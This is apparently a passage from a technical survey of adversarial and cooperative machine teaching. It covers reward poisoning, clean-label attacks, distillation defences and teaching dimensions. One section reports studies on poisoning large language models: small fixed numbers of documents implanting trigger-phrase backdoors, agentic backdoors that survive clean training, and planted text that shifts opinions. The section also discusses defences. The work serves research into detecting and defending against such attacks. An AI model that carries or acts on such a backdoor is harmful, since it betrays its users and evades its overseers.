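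The same rule gives a benevolent teacher who wants to teach quickly a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the model is a single slope, the true slope is 1 and the learner's estimate is 0.9. The true example (1, 1) raises the estimate by 0.001, while the false example (0.5, 1), which lies on a line of slope 2, raises it by 0.00275. Starting from 0, a teacher who can exaggerate can bring the learner to exactly the true slope in about 220 steps, whereas one who shows only true examples needs 459 to come within 0.01 and never reaches it exactly.

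A reinforcement learner uses the rewards from its actions to learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. A teacher can influence it by changing the rewards or by changing where actions lead. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who looks for the smallest change that makes a target policy better than every other policy by a set margin. They proved that the target only has to beat, by that margin, the policies that differ from it in a single state. With two actions in each of 100 states, that means comparing it with 100 policies instead of about 10^30.

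The attacker can always make any policy the best one by changing rewards, but not always by changing where actions lead. If every action in every state gives the same reward, changing where actions lead can't make one policy better than another.

An attacker who acts while the learner is still learning can leave the rewards for the target actions alone and lower the rewards for the others. As the learner comes to favour the target policy, it tries the other actions less often, and the average change the attacker makes to the rewards per step falls towards zero. The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses, only that the learner's average loss compared with the best policy shrinks over time. However, the attacker must know the true environment, which is a demanding requirement outside a simulation.

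*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the same approach for a benevolent teacher. The teacher uses rewards and punishments to teach a simulated dog to walk home from any tile in a four-tile corridor. The dog starts next to the door of its home, and if it always went straight in, it would never learn what to do on the far tiles. The best teacher therefore first lures it away from home and then teaches it the way back, which takes 11 steps on average. The paper's formula for this helpful lesson minimises the teacher's "cumulative attack cost".

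### Poisoning large language models

These methods, from 2015 to 2020, calculate the best attack on learners that need little compute to retrain or on environments the attacker knows completely. Retraining a large language model after every small adjustment to its data would take far too much compute, so researchers who study the poisoning of such models usually plant a certain amount of altered text in the training data and measure the effect.

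An attacker may need to plant a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. The difference matters because larger models train on more text. If the attacker needed a fixed share, it would have to plant more documents for each new generation of models, so size would offer some protection. If a fixed number is enough, adding clean text does not protect the model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The attacker's aim was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant this backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models saw more than 20 times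 as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this had little effect on the attack.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They calculate how strongly a trigger must stand out when only a small share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned. The required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ for a learner with fixed features, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ for one that forms its own features, as modern networks do, because that learner develops a detector for the trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 20, the trigger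 must be about 4.5 times as strong for the first learner and about 2.1 times for the second. Because the required strength still rises, the theory makes a near-constant number of documents plausible but does not derive it.

The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the backdoor was a hidden call to an outside software tool. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

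A harmful action seems to need much more poisoned data if it has to survive further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. All three models saw the same number and share of poisoned documents, so they differed only in size. The larger models learned more from the poisoned data. In the condition most favourable to the attacker, the agents took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% of the test requests, from the smallest model to the largest.

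That training text contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. With a less effective kind of trigger, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model from 20% to 1.4%, with one training run at each level. The 2,500 documents had little effect, even though they were ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

To shift models' opinions, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned, models of all sizes favoured the promoted rival about 19 to 21 percentage points more often. Instruction tuning on unpoisoned data, which teaches a model to answer requests, then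 reduced the shift to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

In this experiment, later training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models than from smaller ones, while in the agent experiment larger models kept more of it. This may be because clean training data rarely contains the trigger for a hidden response, so training on it is unlikely to correct that response, whereas any training in how to answer questions can shift a general preference. Neither experiment tests this explanation, and the two also differ in model size and training method.

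The opinion experiment also provides a rough test of whether the number of poisoned tokens (the fragments of words that models process) matters more than their share of the data, because Graf and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. Before instruction tuning, their preferences had shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. The shifts were less similar for the models with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which were trained on 600,000 and 520,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points.

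For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, the poisoned share of the training data may be the better measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The damage scaled as a power of the poisoned share, and larger models were more sensitive. The shares were also larger than in work on backdoors. This fits the difference in goals, since a rare trigger competes with few clean examples, while general damage competes with all of them.

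### What each defence assumes about the attacker

A defender can inspect data but cannot observe the motive behind them, so each defence depends on an assumption about what an attacker can do or is likely to do. Robust learning, for example, prepares a model to handle corrupted inputs after training. Mei and Zhu rejected it as a defence against poisoning because it assumes that the training data were clean. A robust learner trained on poisoned data would guard against further corruption of those data.

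Many filters rely on poison looking unusual. They remove examples that lie far from the rest or whose content doesn't match their label. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* calls such anomaly detection a first line of defence. Such a filter would catch the single altered year at Lake Mendota but probably miss the hundred small changes. In a test with 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean fine-tuning examples, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that most filter settings caught no poison. The best setting reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean finding all the poison without a false alarm. These filters would have even less to detect if an attacker showed only true examples.

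These filters can also hinder a benevolent teacher. The false example (1, 2), which gives a ridge learner exactly the right slope, would stand out among points on the true line.

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to succeed, a filter has to be nearly perfect. Suppose an attack succeeds with 250 poisoned documents but fails with 100. To leave only 100, the filter must remove 96% of the poisoned documents if the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. Hu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about filtering.

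Another approach is to judge text by its origin. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These measures assume that the attacker cannot write for trusted sources, and comparing copies also assumes that the attacker posted after the earlier copy was made. Ordinary data cleaning already removes much of the planted text, and they estimate that only about 0.13% of web pages would both accept a planted comment and carry it through into a training set. An attacker can compensate by posting on more pages, but requiring logins or limiting how often people can post would make this harder.

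Some defences in reinforcement learning are proven to work, but only under assumptions about the attacker. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows that a learner is guaranteed to be safe if the attacker cannot change any single reward by more than a certain amount. This protects a learner only if something in the system enforces the limit. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead assumes that the attacker changes the rewards only as much as it must to make its chosen policy the best by some margin. The learner can then infer something about the original rewards from the altered ones and choose a policy with a guaranteed minimum performance. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes the rewards more than necessary.

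Defenders can also act after the poisoned training. They can train the model further on clean data, but this relies on the attacker being unable to reach that data too, and on the planted behaviour fading. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor weaken in this way, but the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived several rounds of clean training. Other methods search the finished model for signs of poison. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), they need access to the model's internals and a small set of data known to be clean. Defenders can also check a model's answers against an outside source, such as a medical database, but this works only if the source contradicts what the attacker is spreading, so it would not help with a preference for Boeing.

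Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for instance by asking a person to confirm risky commands. This requires no assumption about how the poison got in or what triggers it. But it assumes that the attack ends in an action that a monitor can recognise as harmful, so it does not protect against poisoning that only teaches the model something false.

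Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose its documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender's advantage is smaller if the attacker can predict the inspection. Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open models publish their data sources and filtering tools, which an attacker could use to refine its text before posting it.

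## An adversarial teacher who may show only true examples

A teacher who labels every example correctly leaves no false label for a filter to find. But correct labels also protect a consistent learner. The true hypothesis $h^*$ agrees with every correct example, so

$$h^* \in VS(D) \quad \text{for every correctly labelled } D.$$

The true hypothesis stays in the version space no matter how many true examples the teacher shows. The teacher can only withhold, repeat or select examples. How much harm this does depends on how the learner chooses among the remaining hypotheses.

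### Half a lesson about the threshold

Suppose the true threshold is again 0.3 and an adversarial teacher chooses everything the learner sees. It shows 0 with the label 0 and 1 with the label 1. Both labels are correct, but every threshold above 0 and up to 1 still fits. The learner's error therefore depends on its own rule for choosing among these thresholds. The last column of the table shows what happens if the teacher adds one more true example, 0.299 with the label 0.

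| Threshold the learner picks | Error after 0 and 1 | Error after 0, 1 and 0.299 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest that fits | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Midpoint of those that fit | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Highest that fits | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the true threshold is close to 0 or 1, the midpoint learner's error is almost one half after it sees only the two end points. The error can't exceed one half, because no point between 0 and 1 is further than that from the midpoint.

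The extra example helps one learner but harms the one that guesses the midpoint of the remaining thresholds. It rules out every threshold up to 0.299, which moves the midpoint from 0.5 to about 0.65, further from the truth. A tutor would show almost the same example, but would add one just above the threshold. An adversary facing a midpoint learner does best to leave out that second example.

### Obstructing and misdirecting

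A teacher obstructs a learner by leaving it uncertain, and misdirects it by making it confident and wrong. A teacher who shows only 0 and 1 has obstructed a learner that concludes the threshold could be almost anywhere, but has misdirected one that concludes the threshold is 0.5 and acts on this.

A learner that answers only when all hypotheses consistent with the examples so far agree is never wrong if the examples are true, because the true hypothesis is always among them. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) analyses such a learner for thresholds. Examples arrive one at a time, some drawn at random and some chosen by an adversary. The learner predicts each label or abstains, and then sees the correct label.

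The adversary can make this learner abstain as often as it likes. If thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 survive, it can present 0.21, then 0.211, then 0.2111, and so on. The learner abstains every time and learns almost nothing from the answers. Heinzler therefore counts only abstentions on random examples against the learner, and the adversary has little power over those. The *n*th random example can fall among the surviving thresholds only if it is closer to the true threshold than all earlier random examples on its side. The chance of this is at most 2/*n*, so the learner abstains on average at most about 14 times in the first 1,000 random examples. The adversary's true examples can only narrow the range of surviving thresholds further.

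To misdirect a learner with true examples, the teacher needs one that goes beyond what the examples establish. Many learners do, because they prefer some consistent hypotheses to others. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, describe this with a preference function $\sigma$, which gives each hypothesis a score. The learner picks the surviving hypothesis with the lowest score. A teacher who wants it to pick a particular hypothesis $g$ must therefore eliminate every rival that scores as low or lower:

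$$\sigma(g) < \sigma(h) \quad \text{for every other } h \in VS(D).$$

Chen and colleagues use this condition for a teacher whose target is true. If $g$ is false and the examples are honest, the teacher cannot eliminate the true hypothesis $h^*$, which is one of the rivals. The teacher can then be sure of success only if $\sigma(g) < \sigma(h^*)$, which means that the teacher must rely on the learner's existing preference for $g$ over the truth. For example, a learner that always picks the simplest surviving hypothesis is safe when the truth is simpler than every alternative.

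Preferences can also depend on what the learner currently believes. Chen and colleagues argue that people often change their beliefs only as much as a new example requires. Suppose such a learner believes that the threshold is 0.9 when it is really 0.3. The adversary can show it thousands of numbers below 0.3 and above 0.9. The learner will predict every label correctly, so it has no reason to change its mind and may well become more confident.

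The teacher can also mislead a learner that treats its examples as a representative sample. Suppose half the rocks in a valley are igneous, and the teacher shows nine igneous rocks and one sedimentary rock, all correctly identified. A learner that estimates proportions by counting will conclude that 90% of the rocks are igneous. Repeating examples has the same effect if the learner counts ten photographs of one rock as ten rocks.

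### Choosing where the learner goes wrong

In these examples the adversary supplied all the data. An attacker who can only add to data from elsewhere has less control, but may still be able to choose which mistakes the learner makes. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a learner that looks for an interval of numbers between 0 and 1 that are labelled positive. All the numbers are actually labelled negative, but the learner guesses that the longest interval containing no negative example is positive.

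Suppose the learner has seen the negative examples 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. It guesses that the interval from 0.6 to 1 is positive, so it correctly labels 0.5 negative. An attacker who wants it to be wrong about 0.5 adds the true negative examples 0.25, 0.7 and 0.85. The longest gap is now from 0.4 to 0.6, so the learner labels 0.5 positive. Its guess now covers a fifth of the range instead of two fifths, so if all numbers are equally likely to come up, the attack has halved the learner's overall error while making it wrong about 0.5.

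The attacker can do this for any number that is not already in the data. It would not work on a learner that guesses the shortest interval containing all the positive examples, because that learner would see no positive examples and correctly guess that there are none.

Blum and colleagues show that attacks on a consistent learner work only where the surviving hypotheses disagree. For thresholds, this region is small once the learner has a reasonable number of random examples. For straight lines that separate two classes of points in a plane, or the equivalent in higher dimensions, no learner can guarantee that only a small share of cases is open to attack. A clear gap between the classes makes a guarantee possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The learner does better when the attacker can add only a few examples, because it then needs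 a number of clean examples roughly proportional to the number the attacker may add.

### How more true data can hurt

Blum and colleagues' attacker knows which case the learner will face. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker without this knowledge. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) therefore calls that setting weaker, but adding true examples can still harm the learner.

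The learner's data begin with *n* clean examples, drawn independently at random. An adversary who knows the true hypothesis sees these examples and adds as many more as it likes, all correctly labelled. The learner receives all the examples shuffled together and cannot tell which are clean. Its score is its error on a new random case, which the adversary does not control. Larsen and colleagues call this a monotone adversary, a term computer scientists already used for an adversary who may make only changes that seem helpful.

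The results depend on the VC dimension *d* of the class of hypotheses, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives the label 1 to a lower number and 0 to a higher one. Intervals have VC dimension 2. With clean data alone, the best achievable expected error is of the order of *d*/*n*. With the additions, Larsen and colleagues proved the following:

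| Learner | Examples the adversary adds | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent learner that outputs a surviving hypothesis | Any number | At most of order $(d/n)\log(n/d)$ |
| Majority vote over sub-samples of at least *t* examples | $2n/t$ | At least of order $(d/n)\log(n/d)$ for some classes |
| One-inclusion graph | $n$ | At least 1/4 for some class with $d=1$ |
| One-inclusion graph, additions chosen without seeing the clean data | Any number | At most $d/(n+1)$ |

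The consistent learner is safe because any hypothesis it picks must agree with all the data, including the clean examples. By a standard theorem, with high probability, every hypothesis that agrees with $n$ random examples has an error of at most about $(d/n)\log(n/d)$. The additions do not weaken this bound, because they cannot make a bad hypothesis fit the clean examples. The drawback is the logarithmic factor, which is about 7 for $n = 10{,}000$ and VC dimension $d = 10$.

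The learners that avoid the logarithm on clean data rely on more than agreement with the examples. The one-inclusion graph algorithm relies on symmetry. It puts the new case together with the training examples and considers every labelling of these points that the hypotheses allow. Where two labellings differ at a single point, it decides in advance which one to follow if that point is the new case. It makes these choices so that not too many go against any one labelling. With a VC dimension of 1, at most one choice goes against the true labelling, so at most one of the *n* + 1 points would be predicted wrongly if it were the new case. With clean data the new case is equally likely to be any of these points, so the expected error is at most 1/(*n* + 1).

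To break this algorithm, Larsen and colleagues use a set of items, each with a twin. Their proof works for any large *n*, but for illustration, say there are 200 items and the learner gets 100 clean examples drawn from them. The true hypothesis labels everything negative. Each false hypothesis labels only one item and its twin positive. For every item the learner has seen, the adversary adds the twin, correctly labelled negative.

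Without the twins, each of these false hypotheses could differ from the truth at just one of the points being compared. The algorithm had to decide many such cases and could get only one wrong. With the twins, the hypotheses about items already seen differ from the truth at two points, so the only such case left is the new item. The algorithm can now make its one permitted mistake there, and a version that decides at random does so half the time. At least half the items are new to the learner, so its expected error is at least 1/4. A consistent learner that picked any surviving hypothesis would be wrong about at most one item in 200.

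Majority voting fails because the adversary can cause the voters to make the same mistakes. Each voter learns from a sub-sample, and on clean data their mistakes are independent enough to cancel out. In the construction, the adversary finds *d* items missing from the clean sample and adds several copies of a "marker" example that corresponds to exactly this set. Any voter whose sub-sample contains the marker labels those items positive. With enough copies, the marker appears in most of the sub-samples, so the majority vote is wrong too. With three voters, each trained on a third of the data, six copies are enough.

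Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that a voter that responds to markers in this way is artificial, and they extended the proof to voters that pick a surviving hypothesis at random. The classes of hypotheses are still contrived, though, and in all their constructions a learner that took the majority vote of all hypotheses in the class would make no errors.

They left open whether a better learner could always match the clean rate. Johny (2026) reports in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* that Mehrotra has since settled the question. For VC dimension 2 or more, there are classes for which no learner can avoid the logarithm. The adversary can take samples produced by two different truths and add correct examples to each until the data sets are identical, so the learner cannot tell which truth produced its sample. For classes of VC dimension 1, such as thresholds, a suitable learner keeps the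 clean rate.

Some learners lose nothing at all. Johny calls a learner insertion-stable if correct additions can only shrink the set of cases it gets wrong. If $S$ is the clean sample, $T$ is the sample after the additions and $E$ is the set of errors, then

$$S \subseteq T \quad \Longrightarrow \quad E(T) \subseteq E(S).$$

The learner's error after the additions is therefore never larger than it would have been on the clean sample, however the adversary chose them.

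The Closure algorithm is an example of an insertion-stable learner. It labels a case positive only if every surviving hypothesis does. For thresholds, it places the estimate at the lowest number labelled 1, so a true example can lower the estimate towards the true threshold but never past it. The midpoint learner is not insertion-stable, since the true example 0.299 increased its error from 0.2 to 0.35.

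For intervals, rectangles and other classes in which the overlap of two hypotheses is itself a hypothesis, Closure's expected error is at most $(21d+34)/n$, whatever examples the adversary adds. But Johny points out that stability alone does not make a learner good, because a learner that ignores its data is perfectly stable. Stability also does not help against a teacher who withholds examples. When the adversary supplies all the data and shows only 0 and 1, Closure puts the threshold at 1, the worst estimate in the first table.

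The same theory applies to people who mean well. Johny mentions practitioners who look through their training images and then add rotated copies or duplicate the rare kinds. Their additions depend on the sample, just as the adversary's do, so the usual guarantees for random data no longer apply. The proofs concern the worst possible additions, which a practitioner has no reason to choose, so they don't show that practitioners' additions usually do harm.

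### The distillation game

Sometimes an adversarial teacher is defending itself against the student. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another. A company that sells access to a strong model wants the model's outputs to be useful to customers, but a competitor can collect the same outputs and train a copy. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) treat this as a game between the model's owner and a student trained without the owner's consent in *The Distillation Game*.

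Like the person who alters their photographs before posting them, the owner is technically an adversarial teacher, though the student may be the one in the wrong. The student may be taking something that was expensive to build, or acquiring abilities that the owner did not want to spread for safety reasons. The owner obstructs the student's learning without trying to instil a false belief.

Honesty in the strict sense is not required here. In place of correct labels, the owner faces a limit on how far its published outputs may depart from those of its original model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, and let $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ be the corresponding probability for the version the owner releases. The student can give some of the released outputs more weight than others in its training, which produces an effective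 distribution $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The value $v(x,y)$ measures how much the student gains from training on an output. The owner and the student then solve

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}}\; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[v(x,y)],$$

where the expectation is over prompts and over outputs drawn from $\pi_{\text{eff}}$. The release must stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original model, and the student's distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the release. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger $\varepsilon$ lets the owner defend itself more strongly at its customers' expense. A student with $\rho = 0$ is passive and trains on the outputs as they come.

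With the other side's behaviour held fixed, each side has a simple best response:

$$\pi^*_{\text{eff}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi^*_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}.$$

The numbers $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are never negative and depend on the budgets $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$. These formulas are called exponential tilts. Their exponents have opposite signs because the student gives more weight to the outputs that teach it most, while the owner makes those same outputs rarer. The exponential form comes from the limit on divergence, since shifting many probabilities a little uses less of the budget than eliminating an output altogether.

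For example, suppose the original model answers a question half the time with a full solution, worth 1 to the student, and half the time with a bare answer, worth 0. With $e^{\lambda} = 3$, the owner reduces the share of full solutions from a half to a quarter. If the student's $e^{\eta}$ is also 3, the student triples the weight of each solution, which brings the share back to a half. When both use these formulas, the tilts combine into $e^{(\eta-\lambda)v}$, so a student with a large enough budget can reverse the owner's change. But the student cannot give weight to anything the owner never published.

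The formula gives only the owner's best reply to a student whose behaviour is fixed. In the full game, the owner moves first and must anticipate the reweighting. Allouah and colleagues prove that this game has an optimal pair of strategies, but their practical defences use the simpler formula.

To apply it, the owner needs an estimate of $v$, and it doesn't know which model the copier will train. It can use a small model of its own as a stand-in. One existing defence, antidistillation sampling, estimates from this stand-in's gradients how much each output would help a student, which is slow. Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the amount by which the original model finds an output more likely than the stand-in does: $v = \log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_{\text{stu}}$. Putting this into the owner's formula gives

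$$\pi^*_{\text{rel}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{stu}}^{\,\lambda},$$

a blend of the strong model and the weak one, known as a product of experts. The owner hides what its model knows by writing a little more like a model that doesn't know it.

They tested both defences on grade-school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The adaptive student used the same outputs as the passive one but gave more weight to those it estimated to be useful.

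| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points. It lowered a passive student's accuracy by 23 points, but an adaptive student's by only about 5. Results on a harder set of mathematics problems followed the same pattern with more noise. The adaptive student asked no new questions and rewrote nothing, so a determined copier would probably recover more of the lost accuracy.

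The outputs partly explain this. One output that the adaptive student largely ignored began with a sentence about a spaceship's speed and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over. Such text hinders a student that trains on everything. A student that can recognise it loses little by skipping it, but customers still have to read it.

Owners can also withhold information, and several companies now show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Allouah and colleagues found that a small student model learned less from commercial models' summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned a good deal.

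## Cooperation by agreed conventions and the rule against collusion

In the threshold problem, an adversary could mislead a learner with true examples because the learner preferred some thresholds consistent with the examples to others. Such preferences can also help a benevolent teacher, who doesn't have to teach what the learner will assume anyway.

Suppose that at most one of *n* objects is positive. There are *n* + 1 hypotheses: "no object" and, for each object *i*, "exactly object *i*". For example, a mechanic might tell a customer which of 100 parts is defective, if any. With 100 objects, this is the class of 101 hypotheses from the first section with the labels swapped. A classic teacher therefore needs one example to teach "exactly object 3" but must show all *n* objects to teach "no object".

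If the learner assumes "no object" until an example contradicts it, the teacher needs no examples to teach "no object" and one to teach any other hypothesis. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) uses this class to argue that the classic teaching dimension fails to capture cooperation. A learner that can rely on the teacher to show a positive object whenever there is one doesn't need to see 100 negative ones.

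Conventions can shorten lessons in richer classes too. In the classic model, a teacher needs six examples to teach a rectangle on a grid. Two opposite corners are enough if the learner always assumes the smallest rectangle that contains the positive examples.

The saving is larger for rules that list required features, such as "has wings and no teeth". With ten yes-or-no features, a classic teacher needs 1,024 examples to teach the worst case, the rule that nothing satisfies. Zilles and colleagues show that two examples are enough for any rule if the learner assumes the most specific rule that fits. The teacher picks two positive examples that share only the required features.

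### Telling a convention from a code

Teacher and learner could also agree on a code unrelated to the content of the examples. They could number the objects and the hypotheses in advance and decide that showing the *i*-th object, whatever its label, means the *i*-th hypothesis. If there are at least as many objects as hypotheses, one example is then enough to teach any hypothesis.

A 20-by-20 grid has too few points for this, but it has 79,800 pairs of points, enough to give each of its 44,100 rectangles a different pair. The code needs two examples per rectangle, like the smallest-rectangle convention, and every label is correct. Yet the examples may give no evidence of where the rectangle is. If the theory allowed such codes, the number of examples would no longer measure how hard a class is to teach.

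Most later work excludes codes with a condition from Goldman and Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1996). Let $T(c)$ be the teaching set for hypothesis $c$, with labels that agree with $c$, and let $L(S)$ be the learner's answer after it has seen the examples $S$. The condition is

$$L(S) = c \quad \text{for every } S \supseteq T(c) \text{ whose labels all agree with } c.$$

Once the learner has seen the teaching set, further correctly labelled examples must not change its answer. *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains that the extra examples support the target even more strongly than the teaching set did, so they should not turn the learner away from it.

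The smallest-rectangle convention meets the condition because any further positive example lies inside the rectangle that the two corners already span, and any further negative example lies outside it.

The code does not satisfy the condition against collusion. Suppose it assigns the points *p* and *q* to rectangle A and the points *r* and *s* to rectangle B, and all four points lie outside both rectangles. A code drawn at random will contain many such cases. If the learner sees all four points, labelled negative, it has received the complete lessons for both A and B, and the labels fit both rectangles. The condition would then require it to answer both A and B.

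Zilles and colleagues describe the condition in terms of an imagined adversary who intercepts the lesson on its way to the learner. The adversary may add any number of true examples but may not remove an example or change a label. Teacher and learner meet the condition if the learner still reaches the target, whatever the adversary adds. The monotone adversary of the previous section used the same powers to do harm, whereas this one is a way to check that the lesson works as evidence. The check works because adding true examples can only strengthen the evidence for the target but can change the meaning of a coded message.

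The condition also rejects some conventions that look sensible. Take three points in order, with a threshold somewhere among them. A teacher might show that point 1 is negative to mean "the threshold is just after point 1", and that point 3 is positive to mean "the threshold is just before point 3". A learner could work out both meanings by assuming that the teacher chooses examples close to the threshold. But a learner that sees both examples can't tell which threshold the teacher meant, because both thresholds are consistent with both examples.

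Zilles and colleagues therefore defined collusion differently. They required that the result not depend on the order or names of the objects and hypotheses, or on which label counts as positive. Their definition permits the threshold lessons and forbids the numbering code. In the threshold case, the teacher can also meet Goldman and Mathias's condition by always showing the lowest positive point to a learner that assumes the highest threshold that fits the examples.

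### Three measures of cooperative teaching

The simplest kind of convention is a ranking. In preference-based teaching, the learner picks the highest-ranked hypothesis that agrees with the examples. Write $c \succ c'$ if the learner prefers $c$ to $c'$. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples needed for the hardest hypothesis under the best possible ranking:

$$PBTD(C)=\min_{\succ}\,\max_{c\in C}\,\min\{|S| : c\in VS(S) \text{ and } c\succ c' \text{ for every other } c'\in VS(S)\}.$$

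The ranking may leave some hypotheses unranked against each other, but it must not contain cycles. Chen and colleagues' preference function works the same way, except that their teacher must accept the learner's existing preferences, whereas here the teacher and learner may choose the ranking that makes lessons short.

Zilles and colleagues' recursive teaching derives a ranking from the class itself:

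1. Find the hypotheses with the smallest classic teaching sets, and set them aside together with those sets.
2. Repeat this with the hypotheses that are left, ignoring the ones already set aside.
3. Stop when no hypotheses are left.

The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used. When a lesson fits several hypotheses, the learner prefers the one the procedure set aside last. With two or more objects, the first round sets aside every "exactly object *i*", with one example each. Only "no object" remains, and it needs no examples because there are no other hypotheses left to rule out. The teacher and the learner can each work this out alone, provided both know they are using this procedure.

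Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) point out in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that the recursive and preference-based dimensions are equal for finite classes. They then ask how few examples any convention could need while still meeting Goldman and Mathias's condition. Two hypotheses $c$ and $c'$ clash if the teaching set $T(c)$ agrees with $c'$ and $T(c')$ agrees with $c$. The no-clash teaching dimension is the smallest possible size of the largest teaching set when no two hypotheses clash.

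Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that this number is the exact limit. If two hypotheses clash, the imagined adversary can combine their teaching sets into one set of examples that fits both, as it did with the rectangles, and no learner can pass the test. If none clash, the learner can look for a hypothesis that agrees with all the examples and whose teaching set is among them. At most one hypothesis meets both conditions, so further true examples can't change the answer.

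A class with two switches shows how no-clash teaching can beat every ranking. Each switch can be on or off, so there are four hypotheses, and one example is enough for each:

| Hypothesis | Example shown |
|---|---|
| Both off | *a* is off |
| Only *a* on | *b* is off |
| Only *b* on | *b* is on |
| Both on | *a* is on |

Every example fits two hypotheses. On seeing "*a* is off", the learner chooses "both off" over "only *b* on", and on seeing "*b* is on", it chooses "only *b* on" over "both on". It also chooses "both on" over "only *a* on", and "only *a* on" over "both off", so its preferences form a cycle. Under any ranking, at least one of the four hypotheses needs two examples. With *m* switches, the worst case takes *m* examples under a ranking and half as many, rounded up, under no-clash teaching.

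This convention passes the adversary's test, but it is arbitrary. The example "*a* is off" does not itself suggest that *b* is off too, so the teacher and learner must agree on that meaning beforehand. Zilles and colleagues' definition would rule the convention out, because swapping the names "on" and "off" for switch *b* would change what the example means. Goldman and Mathias's condition therefore rules out codes that further evidence would break, but not all codes.

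### Links to VC dimension

For every finite class, the measures are ordered as follows:

$$NCTD(C) \;\le\; PBTD(C) = RTD(C) \;\le\; TD(C).$$

Researchers have tried to relate them to the VC dimension *d* because *d* largely determines how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way.

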